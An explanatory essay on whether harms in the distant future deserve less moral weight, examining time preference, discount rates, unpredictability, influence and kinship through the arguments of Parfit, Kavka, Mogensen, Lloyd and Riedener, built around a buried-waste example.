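# Do Distant Future Harms Count for Less? The Arguments from Unpredictability, Lack of Influence and Unknown Victims

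## What the arguments claim and where they differ

Many things that people do now will affect others who live long after them. Some nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, and coal burned today is gone for everyone who comes later. Philosophers who study duties between generations ask how much such effects should count in today's decisions, especially harms that will happen in two hundred or a thousand years. Some people answer that these harms should count for little or nothing, but they give different reasons. Some think that a harm counts for less simply because it happens later. Others think that nobody can foresee events so far ahead, that nothing done now will alter them, or that we owe little to victims whom no living person knows.

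People tend to make these arguments together, and someone who loses one can fall back on another, but they are separate claims. Whether an act today can change what happens in 2200 is mostly a factual question, and answering it would not settle the moral question of whether a death matters less because it happens later.

### Weightless, lighter, or out of reach

The moral weight of a harm is how much it counts, if it happens, in deciding what to do. The strongest claim about distant harms is that they have no moral weight. On this view, a death in a thousand years adds nothing to the case against an act that will cause it, even if the agent is certain of the death and could avoid it without sacrificing anything. Few people would accept this claim as stated, but at least one well-known conclusion comes close to it. According to the philosopher Alan Carter, Thomas Schwartz concluded that the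 welfare of distant future generations cannot justify long-range policies such as conserving energy or controlling pollution. Carter thought that nobody had yet rebutted Schwartz's argument.

On a milder view, distant harms count, but for less than near ones, so a death in two centuries is bad but less bad than a death next year. Economists often express this as a percentage by which a harm's weight falls with each year of delay.

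The most modest claim is that we often have no reason to act on distant harms, and it implies nothing about how much those harms matter. Suppose an earthquake will kill a stranger tonight on the other side of the world, and no warning could reach him. His death matters as much as any other, but there is nothing we can do about it. Someone may likewise think that disasters in the year 3000 matter as much as disasters today, but that we can't affect them.

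A имagined remedy that is easy and certain can show which of these claims a speaker holds. If pressing a button would prevent the death in a thousand years, a speaker who thought only that the death was out of reach would now see a reason to press it. A speaker who thought the death counts for less would see a weak reason, and one who thought it counts for nothing would see none. The modest claim, that the death is out of reach, therefore depends on facts that can change, such as whether a new tool or a better forecast is available.

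The same distinction is familiar from decisions about a single life. A woman of thirty may save less for her nineties because she will probably not live that long, without thinking that pain at ninety-two will hurt less, or matter less, than pain at thirty-two. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, thought all plausible theories of self-interest agree that, in judging what is good for someone, we should discount for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness. Whether the rule carries over from one person's later years to other people's lives is a further question.

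### A product of three factors

A simple product makes it easier to see where each argument strikes:

**strength of the reason to prevent a harm = weight of the harm if it happens × size of the harm × change our act makes to its probability**

The formula is this report's own and serves only to sort the arguments of the philosophers discussed here. It is based on the standard idea of expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this product is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and analysts commonly measure the size of a harm by the number of people killed. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person is an expected harm of 0.001 deaths.

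"Probability" here means credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number, in the sense explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The choice of meaning matters for remote events because their frequency can't be calculated from records, as an insurer can do for house fires. Any probability for an event in the thirty-first century has to be someone's judgment on the evidence available now.

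The last factor is the *change* in probability because the probability of a harm doesn't measure how much we can do about it. Suppose one death is certain and unpreventable, while another has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and a repair would rule it out. The certain death has a hundred times the expected harm, but it gives us no reason to act because we cannot change its probability. The unlikely death gives us a reason of 0.01 to make the repair, on a scale where the reason to save one present person from certain death is 1.

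Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.02 that an old tank will leak and kill someone if she leaves it alone, and a credence of 0.005 that it will do so if she repairs it. The repair lowers the probability by 0.015, so with one victim and full weight, her reason to repair the tank has a strength of 0.015. If she came to believe that later deaths matter only half as much, the strength would drop to 0.0075. It would drop by the same amount if she kept full weight but learned that the repair works half as well as she had thought. Two different beliefs therefore give the same figure, and in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* Parfit complained that people confuse them. People who discount a distant harm because it is less likely to happen, and then record this as a discount for time, commit themselves to the claim that the harm is less important, which they may not believe.

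The product leaves out some morally relevant considerations. It ranks a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death (0.001 expected deaths) as worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths (0.0005), although a cautious person might reasonably choose the former to avoid the larger disaster. It also leaves out intention and consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick down at a person from a high building with throwing one down without first checking whether anybody is below, and observes that a calculus of probabilities does not obviously express the moral difference. The product is 0.015 both for the engineer's employer, who filled the tank, and for a passer-by who could do the same repair, though most of us would expect more of the employer. The formula is still useful for locating a disagreement, but it would be a poor guide to everything we owe one another.

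### The buried container

A single example can illustrate all four arguments. A container of toxic waste lies underground. If its wall fails, the waste will reach a well and kill one person who drinks from it. The leak would come in 10 years in one version, 200 in another and 1,000 in a third. Somebody alive today could dig up the container and reseal it at moderate cost.

Buried waste is a common example in this field. *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983), an essay in the public philosophy collection *Energy and the Future*, treats radioactive waste as a paradigm of a moral problem between generations and a good test of intuitions about justice between them. The published example closest to the container example is in Parfit (2010), a companion piece on identity in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. A lazy technician fails to check a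 tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. The container example makes the same assumption for now, but it has only one victim, so that the number of victims does not influence the answer.

| Argument | Factor under attack | Question about the container |
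|---|---|---|
| Time itself | Weight | Is a death in 1,000 years a lesser evil than the same death in 10 years, only because it comes later? |
| Unpredictability | Our estimate of the probability, or of the change in it | Can anyone now give a sensible credence for a leak in 200 or 1,000 years, or for the good that resealing would do? |
| Unalterability | The change in probability | Would a new seal still make a difference after 1,000 years, or will other events have settled the matter by then? |
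| Unknown victims | Weight | Does the death count for less because nobody can say who will die? |

Two of these arguments concern the same factor, but not knowing a victim is different from being distant from them in time. The two are easily confused because everyone who will live in a thousand years is unknown to us. A victim can be unknown but near in time, since a container that leaks in 10 years will probably kill a stranger. A victim can also be known but fairly distant, as when a parent worries about what will happen to a newborn daughter when she is eighty. Someone who discounts harms because the victims are unknown has to explain why the stranger should count for less, while someone who discounts them because of time has to explain this about the daughter.

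The table gives unpredictability a single row, but the term can mean two things. It can mean that the right credence is low. The container may well last until its contents are no longer toxic, or, as Parfit suggests about radiation, someone may invent a countermeasure or a medical remedy before the leak occurs. A low credence still goes into the product like any other number. But unpredictability can also mean that no credence is better founded than its rivals. The formula then has a missing value rather than a zero, and it takes further argument to show that we may ignore the harm.

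Arguments about influence divide in a similar way. Some philosophers argue that nothing we could do would substantially improve the far future, however much we knew (the control challenge). Others argue that effective acts may exist but we cannot identify them (the epistemic challenge). For the container, the control challenge implies that every seal eventually fails, and the epistemic challenge that some seal would hold but no one can tell which.

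None of the four arguments is about the size of the harm. All sides agree that the person at the well would die, and that a death in the year 3000 is as great a loss as a death now.

### The broken glass in the wood

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the best-known case for thinking that when a harm occurs makes no moral difference in itself. A man leaves some broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later it wounds a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the child would have walked through the wood unharmed. Parfit asks whether it matters morally that the child did not exist when the man left the glass.

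If a man leaves glass unburied and it cuts a child the next morning, his carelessness has hurt someone. The child could instead be cut a year later, or a century later. The cut would be as deep and the pain the same, and burying the glass would have taken the same few minutes. Only the delay could excuse him, and most readers find it hard to say why it should.

Parfit compares the case to one about distance in space, in which someone shoots an arrow into a faraway wood and wounds a person there. If he should have known that someone might be in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence, and his distance from the victim does not excuse him. The philosopher William Grey calls the intuition behind such comparisons the Principle of Chronological Impartiality: we should no more disregard or discount people's interests for being remote in time than for being remote in space. The principle applies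 both to the view that harms in the distant future count for nothing and to the view that they count for less.

The glass example is a stronger objection to the view that a harm a century away has no weight than to modest discounting. If we judge that the man wronged the child, then such a harm has some weight, which is a serious problem for the first view. A defender of modest discounting can accept that judgment and hold that the wound counts for nine-tenths of what it would have counted for the next morning, which is still enough to make the man careless. Answering him requires the more exact judgment that the two wounds matter *equally*. Many people make that judgment when they compare the cases side by side, but intuitions about fine differences deserve less trust than intuitions about large ones.

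The case also doesn't test the other factors. In it, the glass is certain to wound a child and burying it would have prevented the wound, so the man's influence on the outcome is not in doubt. Real decisions about the next century are seldom so certain. Because the man causes the harm himself, a person might condemn him and still doubt that we must go to any trouble to remove glass that somebody else has left.

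The century would matter a great deal if moral principles bound only people who can harm or benefit one another. The child cannot harm or benefit a man who died long before, so on this view the child has no claim on him. Parfit mentions the view and simply assumes that we should reject it. Anyone who keeps it has to accept that many people alive today also have no claim on us, because they are too poor or too far away ever to harm or benefit us.

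### Why wishes of the dead are different

A critic of chronological impartiality can point out that in practice we give the dead much less consideration than the living. If a person's place in time can matter when it is in the past, the critic can ask why it shouldn't also matter when it is in the future.

The American political philosopher Gregory Kavka took up this challenge in *The Futurity Problem* (1978). A University of Notre Dame teaching site, God and the Good Life, reprints long excerpts from the essay on its page *Gregory Kavka "The Futurity Problem"*. Kavka agreed that it would be absurd to give the desires of the dead the same weight as those of the living, for two reasons. Nearly all the desires of the dead concerned matters in their own lifetimes, which no one can now change. A few concerned later outcomes that we could still bring about, but the people who had those desires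 will not be there to feel satisfied if we fulfill them or disappointed if we do not.

The notes on God and the Good Life give an example of each. A man cannot give his great-grandmother the horse and buggy that she wanted. A woman's late grandfather hoped that all his descendants would live in Connecticut. She could move there, but he will never know whether she does, and she has no duty to go.

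Neither reason applies to people not yet born. We can make many of their desires more likely to be satisfied, and they will be alive to experience the result. The last factor in the product is zero for the great-grandmother's buggy, because nothing we do changes the probability that she gets it. If the grandfather's wish fails, it fails because it has too little weight. Neither objection applies to the person at the well, since resealing the container might save her and she would be alive to experience the poisoning.

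The reason about experience is open to dispute. On some theories of well-being, it is bad for a person when what she wanted does not happen, even if she never finds out. If such a theory is right, the grandfather may have a small claim after all. That would strengthen the claims of the dead without weakening those of future people, so Kavka's comparison would still hold.

A more serious limit is that he argues by elimination. He explains our neglect of the dead by two facts and shows that neither is true of the unborn, but some third fact that is true of them could still matter. He considers two candidates himself, our ignorance of what future people will want and the contingency of their existence. He concludes only that if we owe sacrifices to desperately needy strangers who are alive now, we owe them to future strangers as well. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to living strangers can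 accept every step of this argument and still leave the container where it is, but could not give the date of the leak as the reason.

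## Whether lateness itself makes a harm matter less

Suppose someone thinks that the man in the wood did a lesser wrong because his glass cut the child after a century rather than the next morning. That person has a pure time preference, which means they give a harm less weight only because it comes later. The word "pure" excludes other reasons for caring less about a late harm, such as doubting that it will happen or expecting its victims to be rich.

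### What a yearly rate does to a harm

If the yearly rate of time preference is d, a harm that happens after t years keeps this share of its weight:

**weight after t years = 1 / (1 + d)^t**

At 5 percent, a harm one year away keeps 1/1.05 of its weight, or about 95 percent. A harm two years away keeps 1/1.05 of that, or about 91 percent. The division repeats every year, so a rate that makes little difference over a decade can make an enormous one over a millennium. The table applies three rates to the death at the well and adds a leak in 100 years to the three versions of the example.

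| Yearly rate | Leak in 10 years | Leak in 100 years | Leak in 200 years | Leak in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 5% | 61% | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.00000000000000000006% |

No positive yearly discount rate reduces the weight of a future harm to zero, so strictly speaking such a rate can't support the claim that distant harms have no moral weight. In practice, though, it can bring their weight very close to zero. A single death today outweighs any number of later deaths if they are far enough in the future. For a billion deaths, the delay required is about 425 years at 5 percent, 2,080 years at 1 percent and 20,700 years at 0.1 percent.

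Parfit argued against discounting in 1983 by pointing out that, at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 400 years. With yearly compounding, the number is nearer 300 million. He also thought a 10 percent rate would give next year's effects more than ten times the weight of effects in 20 years, but the true figure is about six times. These errors don't damage his argument, because hardly anyone who refuses to trade a billion lives for one would agree to trade 300 million.

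The discount rates that governments and economists apply to public projects usually contain more than pure time preference. The standard formula comes from the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1.5, the second term is 3 percent. An economist who sets δ at zero would still discount next year's goods by 3 percent, because they will go to richer people, who benefit less from them. That reasoning applies better to an extra thousand dollars than to a death. Being rich doesn't make being poisoned any less bad for the person at the well, so in the case of the container the dispute is over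 δ.

Mogensen (2019) argues in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions mainly because of their different views on discounting. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent. Stern rejected pure time preference as unethical and kept only 0.1 percent, to allow for the yearly risk that humanity dies out. At Nordhaus's rate, a death in 200 years has about 5 percent of the weight of a death today. At Stern's rate it has 82 percent, and the 18 percent reduction reflects the probability that humanity will have died out by then.

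### Parfit's case against a yearly rate

Parfit thought that when an effect occurs doesn't matter morally in itself. Distance in time roughly correlates with facts that do matter, but so does distance in space. We often live with our families, and most of our fellow citizens live closer to us than most foreigners do. Yet nobody concludes that we may care n percent less about the effects of our acts for each yard of distance.

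The comparison is persuasive, but it depends on time being like space in the relevant way. Riedener offers a more direct test in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. Suppose that at midnight the whole universe will freeze for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. Your partner's birthday is tomorrow, which is now more than a thousand years away. You don't seem to have any less reason to buy a present today. The freeze changes only how much time passes, so if time mattered morally in itself, your reason should be weaker. A defender of time preference might answer that what counts is how much history lies between us and the event, such as the number of generations that live and die in between, but that answer gives up the claim that time itself counts.

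Parfit also examined the six arguments he knew of for a yearly discount rate. One, that distant harms are less likely to happen, is about probability rather than how much a harm matters. He thought the other five also fail to show that a later harm matters less.

Some writers argued that a democratic government should discount the future if its voters care less about it. Parfit replied that this confuses whether voters are right to care less with whether a government should overrule them if they are wrong. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, a democrat could think that the government must respect the vote and still think that the majority is mistaken.

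Another argument for counting later harms for less appeals to opportunity costs. A sum of money is worth more now than in ten years, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. Parfit accepted this about money but pointed out that people can't invest everything they value. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it next year and in every later year. Nobody could have invested next year's enjoyment at a profit, so opportunity costs give no reason to count the later losses for less.

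Compensation is a more difficult case, because compensating for a later harm costs less today. Suppose that $1 million would be adequate compensation for a death at the well, and that invested money earns 5 percent a year after inflation. We would have to set aside about $952,000 today for a leak next year, but only about $58 for a leak in 200 years. This lower cost gives us a reason to worry less about the later leak, though the death it causes is just as bad. The reason also applies only if somebody actually pays. Parfit imagined a policy that causes genetic deformities which nobody can later trace to it, so the victims get nothing. The low cost of compensating them is then irrelevant, but an official who has already built it into a discount rate may overlook this.

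The argument that our successors will be better off has the same weakness, because it is a reason to give less weight to benefits for rich people, whenever they live. If our successors are richer, an extra dollar may do them less good, and we may also think it fairer to help the poor first. Parfit found both points plausible, but some of our successors may be poorer than we are.

Economists have also worried that morality would demand too much without a discount rate. If a small benefit lasts long enough, its total will exceed any sacrifice we could make now. Mogensen reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated, on certain assumptions, that a generation with no time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, which Arrow found unacceptable. Parfit answered that people who share this worry believe in a limit to the sacrifices morality can require, and that a discount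 rate is a poor way to express that limit. Suppose we could prevent either 1,000 deaths in 10 years or a million deaths in 200 years for the same money. Both choices require the same sacrifice. But at a rate of 5 percent, the thousand deaths count as about 614 and the million as about 58, so applying the rate would mean letting the million die.

The last argument appeals to special relations. Most people think that they may, or even should, care more about their own children than about strangers, and somewhat more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. Parfit thought this the most tempting basis for a yearly discount rate, because kinship fades steadily with time. He objected that our concern should stop declining at some point, since it is hard to believe that the fifteenth generation has a stronger claim on us than the sixteenth. He also denied that kinship matters when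 we inflict grave harms. If the American government expected fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it would not be justified in moving the test to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners.

Parfit's replies are strong against the arguments they address. Someone concerned about growth, cost or kinship should count that concern where it applies, and not assume that it grows by the same percentage every year. But the replies don't prove that timing itself makes no moral difference. Someone who thinks a death is less bad simply because it happens later isn't relying on any of the six arguments, and Parfit has little to say against this view beyond the comparison with space.

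### Nearer generations as closer kin

Nordhaus suggested that Stern's impartiality between generations was a product of British utilitarianism. Mogensen points out that it is much more widely shared. John Rawls, perhaps the best-known twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, also found no grounds for discounting future well-being out of pure time preference. Mogensen nevertheless thinks that philosophers have rejected such discounting too quickly. They often argue, as Simon Caney does, that a person's place in time doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing, and so can't reduce her moral status. Mogensen replies that a husband may care more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status. The husband's reason is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her and isn't a reason for everybody.

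Mogensen defends discounting with reasons of this kind. The next generation will be our children, or our nieces and nephews if we have no children. The generation after that will be our grandchildren, and each later generation will be less closely related to us. If we may care more about closer relatives, we may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before it. Mogensen uses "kinship" to mean whatever about family relationships gives relatives reason to favor each other, which may include more than shared genes.

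He rejects Parfit's claim that kinship is irrelevant to grave harms. Many people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. If the one were your own child, your reason not to turn it would be much stronger, and turning it might even be wrong. He adds that many policies affect which people will exist, and that on some accounts an act can't harm people who would not have existed without it. But this second reply doesn't apply to the container case, where the same people are born whatever we do.

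The trolley example shows that being related to someone can add to the reasons against killing them, which Parfit seems to have denied. But it doesn't show that we have less reason than usual to avoid killing people who are not related to us. A parent who refuses to turn the trolley toward her own child has no reason to conclude that strangers matter less than she had thought.

For this reason Mogensen largely accepts Parfit's other objection, that the fading must stop. He describes the extra weight we give relatives as a top-up on the concern we owe everyone. The top-up can shrink with each generation, but even when it is gone, the concern we owe everyone remains. We should therefore never care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today.

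That condition rules out many rates that look modest. At 1.5 percent a year, the well-being of people living 500 years from now counts about 1/1,710 as much as ours. We could accept that weight only if we also valued one member of our own group above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty.

Kinship may also give no reason to discount the later death at the well. If the container lies in a foreign country, the person who drinks from the well in 10 years and the person who drinks from it in 1,000 years are probably both strangers to whoever could reseal it. Mogensen sees the same problem in climate policy, since many people in rich countries are equally unrelated to the present and future inhabitants of poor ones.

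His solution is to ask what the world community should do together. He imagines that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person are drowning. The two mothers can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Nadezhda has no reason of her own to prefer Hiroko's son to the third person, because both are strangers to her. Yet the mothers together seem to have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, humanity as a whole may have a reason that no individual has to favor the next generation. Everyone born later is a descendant of humanity as a whole, so the problem of unrelated strangers does not arise.

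The solution depends on questions that Mogensen leaves open, including who belongs to the world community and whether it can have reasons at all. It also doesn't permit steep discounting. Mogensen argues that the rule about strangers limits the discount even if humanity contains no strangers, because their absence is an accident. We might have discovered human beings on other planets, and it would be strange if their absence allowed us to care less about our descendants. He concludes that, apart from the risk of extinction, the weight of a future person's well-being should plausibly never fall below 1/500. He also thinks morality permits much of this discounting but requires only a little of it.

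A weight of 1/500 is low, but large harms would still matter. If buried waste killed 5,000 people in the year 3000, their deaths would count for as much as ten deaths today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, they would count for less than one-hundredth of a death. Mogensen accepts that on his view the interests of very large future populations could still dominate our decisions.

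### Two missiles

Mogensen argues that nearness in time matters only because it usually goes together with kinship. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He calls this view Robust Temporalism and admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss it.

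Lloyd asks us to imagine a woman who will spend the rest of her life trapped in a military bunker with two missiles. One will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 inhabitants of a town. The other will fire in seventy years and kill all 6,000 inhabitants of another town. She can disarm only one of them. He reports that many of the people he discussed the case with thought she should disarm the missile that fires first, although this means a thousand more people die.

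If they are right, lateness can make a moral difference, though it need not be a large one. We can prefer the 5,000 as long as we give each later death less than five-sixths of the weight of an earlier one, and over seventy years that takes a yearly discount rate of about 0.26 percent. At that rate, a death in 200 years would still have about 59 percent of its weight. Other considerations may also influence people's answers, such as the natural thought that in seventy years somebody might disarm the second missile or evacuate the town, even though the example rules this out.

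Philosophers have often dismissed such intuitions as a failure of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote that people who care less about their own later pleasures have a defective "telescopic faculty," and Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones. Lloyd doubts that a failure of imagination explains the answers about the missiles, because we don't imagine 5,000 strangers in one town much more vividly than 6,000 in another, especially if we assume life will hardly change in the meantime. He also mentions a survey in which people more impatient about their own lives were, if anything, less inclined to discount in public policy.

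Evidence about whether the public thinks later harms matter less is mixed. Critics of time preference often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd examines in detail. Asked to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 percent of respondents thought them equally bad, and 80 percent preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present generation. But answers to other questions in the survey favored saving lives sooner. When Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which corresponds to a yearly discount rate of about 1.2 percent. In another question, 54 percent preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second program would save ten more people.

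Lloyd thinks that these answers can fit together. Someone may believe that two deaths are equally bad but that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, just as a father can believe that he has a stronger duty to save his own child without thinking that child's death would be worse than another's. This is a fair point about the 64 percent, but the other answers are weak evidence for Lloyd's own view. Frederick himself warned that the questions may have suggested to people that they ought to discount, and that some may have doubted whether the later lives would be saved. Even taken at face value, the median answer of 324 gives a death in 100 years almost a third of the weight of a death now.

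Lloyd supports his intuition with an explanation of why nearness in time might matter. At any moment, a person can still influence some events but not others. None of us can now do anything about the Second World War, for example. The woman in the bunker can influence almost all the same events as the people who will be in the first town in five days, but seventy years of those events will be over before the second missile fires. Lloyd suggests that people who could be responsible for the same events have a bond, a little like that between friends or fellow citizens, and so owe each other more.

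Lloyd can use this explanation to answer the comparison with space. Causes can't travel faster than light, so a distant person can't influence quite the same events as we can. But light takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so even an astronaut there shares more of our range of influence than our next-door neighbor will in four seconds. Lloyd also argues that when we must choose which of two people to save at a given time, their distance from us makes no difference to how much of our range they share. He can therefore discount for time without discounting for space in any way that matters on Earth.

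It is less clear that the bond matters morally. Friends have usually done something for each other, and fellow citizens support common institutions, but two strangers who could both influence next week's events may have nothing else in common. Lloyd says that he can't yet define the degree of overlap exactly, and he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to his critics. His explanation also applies only to moral agents, who have duties of their own. It gives no reason to count the poisoning of an infant in 1,000 years for less than the poisoning of an infant in 10, although an infant's poisoning can be just as late as an adult's. In Riedener's example of the frozen universe, Lloyd would also have to accept that our duties to save people "tomorrow" become weaker if a thousand unnoticed years will pass before then.

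### Why the discount has to level off

Lloyd agrees with Parfit and Mogensen that a constant yearly discount rate can't be right. It implies that we should save one person today rather than a billion people far enough in the future, which he finds extremely implausible however distant they are. He thinks the weight of a later death falls at first and then levels off above zero. This fits his explanation, because a special bond only adds to our general duty to save anyone from death.

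When the weight given to future harms falls quickly at first and then levels off, it can cause a foreseeable change of mind. Suppose a government gives deaths in the present year their full weight, deaths in 50 years 60 percent, deaths in 100 years 52 percent and deaths in 150 years 50 percent. It can pay for only one of two projects, which would prevent either 100 deaths in 100 years or 110 deaths in 150 years. Today the earlier deaths count as 52 and the later ones as 55, so it should prevent the later ones. In 100 years, the earlier deaths will count as 100 and the later ones as 66, so it should then switch to preventing the earlier ones. A constant discount rate never causes this reversal, because both weights rise in the same proportion as time passes.

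The philosopher John Broome thinks this kind of incoherence in policy is inconsistent with rational agency. Mogensen thinks the criticism would be fair to a single person but not to a society, because the people who govern in a hundred years will be different people with different children. Lloyd argues that even one perfectly moral person could be in this position. He imagines a man setting up a charity while married to an archaeologist. An oracle tells the man that he will outlive her and marry a cancer researcher. He now has a reason to commit the charity's money to archaeology permanently, although he knows he will later have a reason to spend it on cancer research. Both replies make the reversal easier to accept, but they depend on changes in whom we are close to, so they help a view based on relationships more than a view on which dates matter in themselves.

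Lloyd and Mogensen agree that the weight never reaches zero, but how low it can go makes a practical difference. Lloyd discusses a donor with $3,500, which by one estimate would save one person from dying of malaria. By the most optimistic estimate he cites, spending it on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology would add 500 future lives on average. If each of those lives counts for 1/500 of a present life, the two gifts are about equally good. Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that the weight is lower and that the donor should therefore give the money to fight malaria, whereas Mogensen thinks the weight stays at or above 1/500. Both rely on intuition here, and people's intuitions about a million years are unlikely to be precise.

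### Lives that we could not appreciate

Riedener thinks that neither time nor kinship can justify as much discounting as people want. He argues that even if we owe less to distant descendants than to our families, we still owe a great deal to living people unrelated to us. If we owed the same to each of a quadrillion future people, their interests would outweigh almost everything else. To avoid that result, we would need a reason to care less about people in the far future than about strangers today.

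Riedener proposes two such reasons, both about the kind of life we would lead if we cared equally about everyone. One is authenticity. He describes a Zen teacher who admits to herself that she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy she teaches. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts for the sake of something whose value she doesn't appreciate. To appreciate a value, in his sense, a person has to care about it for the right reasons, in her feelings and desires as well as her actions. But life in a million years may be so unlike ours that we have no idea what friendship or art will be, or whether anything we would recognize as either will exist. If so, we can hardly appreciate what will make those lives good, and it would be inauthentic to care about them as much as about the lives around us.

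His other reason is that helping people in the far future would add much less meaning to our lives than helping our contemporaries. We can influence how people will live in a million years only very indirectly.

The argument from authenticity works better for benefits than for harms. We may be unable to imagine the pleasures of people in a million years, but if they can be poisoned, we have a fair idea of why that would be bad for them. The argument also applies only to harms much later than most of those people worry about. Riedener defines people in the far future as those who will live ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, and he counts those of the next couple of hundred years as roughly our contemporaries. The person who drinks from the well in 200 years is therefore roughly our contemporary, and the person who drinks from it in 1,000 years still lives well before what he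 calls the far future.

He also says that we should plausibly do much more for people in the far future than we do now, and objects only to the idea that their interests should decide almost every question. His reasons are about what caring would do to us, so they leave open how bad the harm is for its victim. A woman who would lead a more authentic life by ignoring the container might have some excuse for leaving it in the ground, but the leak would be just as bad for the person who drank the water.

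## Whether unpredictability lowers the weight of a harm

Some people who reject discounting for time still want a yearly discount rate, because the far future is hard to predict. We can be fairly sure what will happen to an old container next year, but much less sure what will happen to it in two centuries. They argue that a harm predicted for the later date should therefore count for less. Parfit thought this argument confuses two questions: whether a prediction about the further future is less likely to be true, and whether, if it is true, the harm matters less because it comes later.

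He thought that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be true, but that this doesn't show that the harms matter less. Suppose a geologist is responsible for two containers. Her credence is 0.5 that the northern one will kill somebody in 10 years unless she reseals it, and 0.1 that the southern one will kill somebody in 200 years. She has five times as much reason to reseal the northern one. Then a new survey convinces her that the southern container is certain to leak and kill somebody. If doubt was her only reason for caring less about the later death, she now has twice as much reason to reseal the southern container. If she still cares less about the later death, it must be because of its distance in time or because of kinship.

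Doubt about a prediction therefore belongs in the probability of the harm, not in its weight. Including it in both counts it twice. If the geologist had set the probability of the southern death at 0.1 and then cut its weight to a tenth because it was so uncertain, the strength of her reason to prevent it would have been 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Parfit used the term "probabilistic discount rate" for counting a prediction for less because it may be false. Such a rate could lead us to ignore an escape of radiation in 400 years if we were optimistic enough about future countermeasures and cures. Parfit did not object to this, because deaths that do not occur do not matter. But to discount the later deaths as heavily as a time discount of 5 percent a year does, we would have to think them about 300 million times less likely than the same deaths today. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 in 1,000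 chance that medicine will have made no progress against radiation should divide the weight of the later deaths by no more than about 1,000.

### A parcel on a bus

Uncertainty about whether a harm will happen is also a poor excuse for risking it. The philosophers R. and V. Routley made this point in *Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future* (1978), an essay in the anthology *The Ethics of the Environment*. In their example, someone who sends a dangerous parcel by bus can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whether it would leak on the way.

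Suppose the parcel has a 1 in 20 chance of leaking and a leak would kill three passengers. Sending it then causes an expected 0.15 deaths, which is a large harm compared with the price of a stronger box, even though the passengers will probably be fine. Nobody would expect the passengers to prove that the parcel will leak before they could complain. Uncertainty would help the sender's case only if it made the chance of a leak very small, comparable to the risks that passengers accept whenever they board a bus.

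The passengers are alive and the journey takes hours, so the example can't show that we know as much about the distant future as the sender knows about his parcel. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, takes the opposing side and argues that our responsibility to future people is limited because we can't foresee how science and technology will develop. This is plausible for many of the things we might leave them. We don't know which metals or fuels they will want, so we can hardly have a strict duty to save a particular ore for them. Poisoning is different, because we know roughly what poison does to a human body. Future technology might protect the person at the well, but it might also endanger her, for instance if better drills let people sink wells into rock that nobody can reach today. Our ignorance about technology should make us less confident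 in any estimate of the risk, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero.

### Surviving a yearly hazard

A fixed yearly discount for probability is exactly right in one situation, when some event would make a later harm impossible and has the same chance of happening every year. Human extinction is the usual example, because it would leave no one to be harmed. The yearly probability of such an event is its hazard rate, h.

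The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. If we divide each year into shorter and shorter periods and spread the same risk evenly over them, the result approaches a formula that is easier to handle:

**chance of surviving t years = e^(−ht)**

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The two versions give nearly the same result when the hazard is small. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, both give an 81.9 percent chance of surviving 200 years.

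Stern used a hazard rate of this kind, 0.1 percent a year, to allow for extinction in his review of the economics of climate change for the British government. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo (2019) notes that this rate implies a roughly 10 percent chance that humanity will die out by 2100. Over 1,000 years, the chance of survival falls to 37 percent.

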